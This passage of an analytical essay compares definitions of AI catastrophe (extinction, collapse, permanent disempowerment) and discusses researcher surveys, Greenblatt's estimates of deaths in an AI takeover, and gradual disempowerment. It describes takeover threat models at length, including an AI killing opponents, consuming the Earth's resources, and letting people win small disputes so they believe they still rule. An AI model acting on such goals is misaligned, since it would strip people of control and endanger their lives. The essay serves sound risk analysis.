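A later forecasting study used a broader outcome, extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Jhrosenberg, one of its researchers, explained in a forum discussion that a collapse was unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below one million. This outcome includes a ruined world that the tournament's extinction threshold would miss, but it still does not consider who has control.

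Two imaginary cases show how far these definitions differ. In the first, an AI takes over and billions of people live in comfort but can never change course, like Russell's lotus eaters. In the second, an AI designs a plague that kills all but 10,000 people within a year. The AI then breaks down, and the survivors' descendants rebuild a free civilization.

| Definition | Comfort without control | Near-extinction, then full recovery |
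|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (Bostrom, Ord) | Yes, if a much better future was possible | No |
| Permanent disempowerment (Carlsmith) | Yes | No |
| Extinction (tournament) | No | No |
| Catastrophe (tournament) | No | Yes |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | No | No |

Most people alive today would dread the second case far more, because they would almost certainly die in it. But it counts as a catastrophe under only one of the five definitions.

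### The question AI Impacts asks

Journalists often quote AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, which combines survival and control in one question. Researchers estimate the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version of the question covers only cases caused by humans' inability to control AI, and a third covers only the next 100 years. Each researcher answers only one version.

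*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports median answers from 2023 of 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about inability to control AI. The general question should have had the higher median, because it also covers other ways AI could cause the outcome, such as by helping terrorists. Different people answered each version, which may explain part of the gap, but the mention of control probably made the danger easier to imagine. The control version is also partly circular. If disempowerment means a lasting loss of control, respondents were estimating how likely an inability to control AI is to lead to a loss of control.

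AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. AI Impacts had invited nearly 20,000 people, and about a tenth replied. Portfolio correctly warns that the question covers more than extinction.

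Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in an earlier round. He objected that many of the questions came from an "existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other skeptics refused too, the published figures are too high. But people who find the subject too alarming to think about may also have refused, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

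Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, posed the general question to 241 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Their median answer was also 10%, and nine-tenths of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The same range for researchers in 2023 was 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. If so, their answers to the merged question look like new evidence but partly repeat the old answers.

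### Safety researchers who disliked the question

In February 2026, before a meeting, 59 people who lead or influence work on AI safety and other existential risks answered a similar question about the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Their median answer was 25% and their mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. These people chose to work on such risks mostly because they already thought them serious, so their median is not a reliable guide to what AI researchers in general think.

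Several of them disliked giving a single number. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that the future might still be good in that case. Another would not count it as disempowerment if carefully considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as we know them were gone. A third distinguished losing control by accident from deliberately handing it to AI successors that kept many human values. A fourth asked how much control most people have over their lives even now.

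These objections affect the median. Two people who expected the same future, with AI in charge and human values largely intact, could have answered 5% and 60% because they understood "disempowerment" differently. Some of the wide spread in answers must come from such differences, but the published figures do not show how much.

### What a merged figure leaves out

The merged probability M is the sum of two separate ones:

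M = E + D

E is the chance that humans go extinct, and D is the chance that they survive but permanently lose control. Suppose one researcher puts E at 9% and D at 1%, and another puts E at 1% and D at 9%. Both report a total risk (E + D) of 10%, though the first thinks extinction is nine times as likely as the second does.

They would also want different precautions. The first researcher might fund vaccines, shelters and food stores, which could save people from a deliberate plague but would not help people who had gradually handed their decisions to machines. The second would care more about keeping courts, armies and power grids under human command, and about being able to switch an AI off.

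A change in M is just as hard to interpret. AI Impacts' median for the general question rose from 5% to 10% in a year, but researchers may have come to think extinction more likely, loss of control more likely, or both. Subtracting an extinction estimate from a merged one doesn't help either. According to Grace and colleagues, the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 3%. The merged median from 2023 was 5%, but the difference of two percentage points is not an estimate of D, because the 5% came from other people answering a question with no deadline.

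Combining extinction and disempowerment in one survey question is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether researchers consider the danger serious. Both outcomes would end humanity's say in its future, the word "similarly" excludes mild losses of influence, and a long survey has room for only so many questions. The combined answer is less useful for deciding what to do about the danger.

### The case for counting deaths

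Few things matter more to people alive today than whether AI will kill them and their children, so it makes sense for them to care most about survival. Many would gladly let machines make the big decisions if the alternative was death. Anyone who puts control first may be giving too little weight to the deaths of billions.

Strictly, this argument favors counting deaths over asking whether the species survives. If an AI killed seven billion people and spared one billion, humanity would have survived, but that would not help the people killed. The Forecasting Research Institute still uses deaths as its measure. In late spring 2026 it asked about a disaster in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

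In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AI took over. He defines takeover as AI systems seizing effectively all power while acting flagrantly against their developers' intentions. If that happened, he expects about half of the people then alive would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years at around 25%.

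He thinks most of the danger comes from industry. An AI that expanded its factories as fast as it could might boil the oceans or take the Earth apart for materials, and everyone would die unless it made some effort to prevent that. But to keep people alive, it would probably have to delay its expansion by less than a month and give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

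Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that the AI would have at least this slight motive. During training, it might have picked up some concern for people, or other powerful beings, such as aliens it met later, might compensate it for sparing them. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because rival AIs were racing one another or the AI never got round to acting on it. That leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and suffices. He then adjusts for AIs that care much more and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly. He arrives at a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills most people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

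The takeover itself could also be deadly, because a weak AI might need to kill its opponents to win. Greenblatt adds 5% for extinction by this route and 4% for an AI that wants people dead, which brings the total chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects 35% of people to die on average. That adds 26%, so the expected death toll is about half of all people.

Greenblatt describes these numbers as rough guesses, and none comes from data. The result depends most on the 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to spare people. One reader replied that the chance of an AI caring even slightly is at most 10 to 15%, because developers who had managed to instill real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. With 12.5% instead of 85%, the chance that a slight motive exists and is sufficient falls from about 70% to 10%, and extinction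 becomes the likely result. This objection seems strong if the AI learned its concern for people from its designers, but weaker if it spares people because someone else offers it something in return.

Greenblatt doesn't think most people should act differently depending on whether an AI takeover would kill 25% or 90% of humanity, because they should try to prevent it and the survivors would be powerless either way. But the death toll matters to anyone deciding whether to delay AI development. About 60 million people die each year, and some supporters of fast progress hope that AI will cure much of what kills them. Someone who counted only the lives of people now alive would accept a higher risk of takeover if people usually survived a takeover than if everyone usually died.

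Greenblatt also notes that an AI with only a slight motive might destroy the rest of the living world but keep people in a shelter, where they would survive much as Socorro doves do in aviaries.

### The case for putting control first

The best argument for using control as the measure is that whoever has it decides how humans do on the other four. An agent that controls humanity's future can keep people alive or kill them, let their numbers grow or shrink, and leave them alone or run their lives. Doing well on the other measures does not give a species control. Farmed mink in Denmark were numerous and well fed, but that did not protect them from the cull.

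People who have control can also correct their mistakes. Voters can replace a government that adopts a bad policy, and doctors can stop prescribing a medicine that turns out to be harmful. Once people lose control, they have to live with someone else's mistakes, including well-intentioned ones.

The argument becomes stronger over long periods. If an AI has a probability p of turning against people in any given century, the chance that it has not done so after n centuries is

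(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1%, people have a 99% chance of getting through the first century but a 37% chance of getting through a hundred centuries. Kindness that looks dependable over one lifetime may therefore be very unreliable over the ten thousand years that interest Bostrom and Ord.

### Losing control to an AI with good values

Some people accept all of this and still deny that losing control must be a catastrophe. They think control is useful only because it gets people other things, such as long lives, friendship and knowledge. If an AI shared human values and was better at achieving them, people would still have those things after losing control. Two of the safety researchers who disliked the merged question seem to hold something like this view.

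Their best example is the succession of generations. Nobody alive in 1800 has any control over the world today. Their descendants have abolished laws that many of them thought sacred, and hardly anyone considers this a disaster for the people of 1800. Parents expect to hand the world to children who will change it, and mostly hope they will keep what was best. Machines that had learned from human writing and cared about what humans care about could be similar heirs.

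But parents give up control as they age and die, and their children can in turn change course. A handover to AI could happen while billions of people still had plans, and their children would never gain control. Sparrow would add that people under a benevolent AI still have a master.

It is also hard to say what sharing human values would involve. People disagree about religion, property and how to treat animals, so an AI that held all their values would have to settle their disputes somehow. Most people value making important decisions themselves, and an AI that shared this value would presumably leave them a good deal of control, or give it back when they asked. Refusing ever to give any back would be some evidence that it did not share their values.

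This doesn't defeat the third view, because people might freely choose less control, as patients do when they let a surgeon decide for them. But patients can usually choose another surgeon next time. The third view is most convincing when people can reverse the handover, in which case they haven't permanently lost control.

### Whether control comes first

The claim that control determines everything else explains why a species' good scores on other measures can disappear, but it doesn't show that they will. Mountain gorillas in the Virungas grew in number while people gained increasing control over the gorillas' future. Greenblatt expects about half of humanity to survive an AI takeover, and Freitas-Groff's rough averages across several kinds of past case also put the probability of losing resources to AI well above that of extinction. An argument from "AI will control our future" to "AI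 will kill us" also needs a premise about the AI's goals.

The sum over many centuries also leaves out the risks people run when they keep control, such as nuclear war, to which the same formula applies. Ord put humanity's total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, with AI as the largest part. If p were higher under human rule than under a stable and kind AI, humans would be more likely to survive under the AI. People in control can try to lower p, which helps only if they actually do so, whereas people who have lost control have to hope that p is low under the AI.

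A species can lack control over its survival without anyone else having that control, as the Rocky Mountain locust's extinction showed. If many AI systems were competing with one another, human survival might depend on the side effects of that competition.

Control by "humans" can also mean control by very few of them. If a dictator used obedient AI systems to rule the world forever, our species would still determine its own future in the sense that one of its members did, but most people would be as helpless as they would be under a machine. Of the 59 safety leaders surveyed in 2026, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from seizing power with AI's help. We therefore need to measure how many people share control, as well as whether the species has it.

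### Gradual disempowerment

In most stories of AI takeover, people lose everything at about the same time, which makes it hard to tell what each loss contributes. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could instead lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit, without a hostile AI or a sudden leap in what AI can do.

They argue that companies and states have reason to keep people reasonably content, because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and its owners pay the taxes, companies and states can ignore people's wishes with less harm to themselves. People's losses of influence reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits lobbying for laws that leave workers with even less power. Each company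 or ministry that replaces people with AI may be acting sensibly, since any that refused would fall behind its rivals.

Human control over the future falls throughout this process, but population and wealth might not. Output could grow enormously, and some of it could reach people as pensions, dividends or public services. A government statistician who tracked births, deaths and income might see nothing wrong until people had already lost the power to change anything.

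*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a worse outcome of the same process, in which AI displaces people from paid work and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The two versions begin alike but differ on whether people without economic value still receive a share.

States that live on oil money provide a partial test, since they too can manage without taxing their citizens' work. Saudi Arabia's citizens pay no personal income tax and can't vote out the king, yet most live far better than their grandparents did. Oil made Equatorial Guinea rich by African standards, but most of its people remained poor under a president who has ruled since 1979. In both countries, how people live depends largely on what the rulers do with the money. Norway was already a democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and its parliament still decides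 how much of the proceeds the government may spend.

These cases support the modest form of the claim about control, which is that people without control may do well or badly but can do little about which. Norway's experience also suggests that people may keep control over a new source of wealth if they have strong institutions before it arrives. The comparison with AI is loose, however, because AI, unlike oil, could write laws or persuade voters.

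Critics have questioned whether the gradual scenario is plausible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such scenarios assume technical progress continues uninterrupted while humans gradually lose power. But millions of people losing their income would probably protest, strike and vote for restrictions while they still could, and the disorder might interrupt that progress. People who stay comfortable have less reason to resist, so a gradual loss of power in which population and wealth hold up may be harder to stop.

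### Asking a chicken

In a podcast interview in June 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the "apex intelligence" should ask a chicken.

The remark spread widely, and most people who repeated it took it as a warning. But someone who judged by survival or population size could find it reassuring, since no bird has ever been more numerous than the chicken. The remark works as a warning only about welfare and autonomy, because chickens live in poor conditions and humans decide when they die.

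Hinton also worries about human survival. In September 2026 he told the BBC that it was not unreasonable to put the odds of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at one in ten, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The comparison for that danger is the passenger pigeon, which humans drove to extinction. It is consistent to fear both futures, but making one less likely may not help with the other.

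### Two questions instead of one

Anyone who gives odds on AI risk should give at least two figures, one for deaths and one for the loss of human control. Whether a future without human control could still be good is a separate question, which people should debate openly instead of leaving each survey respondent to decide it privately.

Pollsters have already asked the public about the first two separately. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control, as SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports. The second question did not cover whether the loss of control would be permanent, so it does not fully measure disempowerment.

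Researchers could ask two more exact questions. The first is how likely AI is to kill more than half of humanity by 2100. The second is how likely it is that by 2100 people could no longer replace or switch off the most powerful AI systems, even if most governments agreed to do it. The second outcome could occur with or without the first, and respondents could give the two any probabilities without deciding what "disempowerment" means.

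The question about control would be much harder to settle afterwards. If governments never tried to switch the systems off, nobody would find out whether they could have. An AI in control might also let people win small disputes so that they kept believing they were in charge. Deaths are far easier to count, which is probably one reason forecasters keep asking about them.
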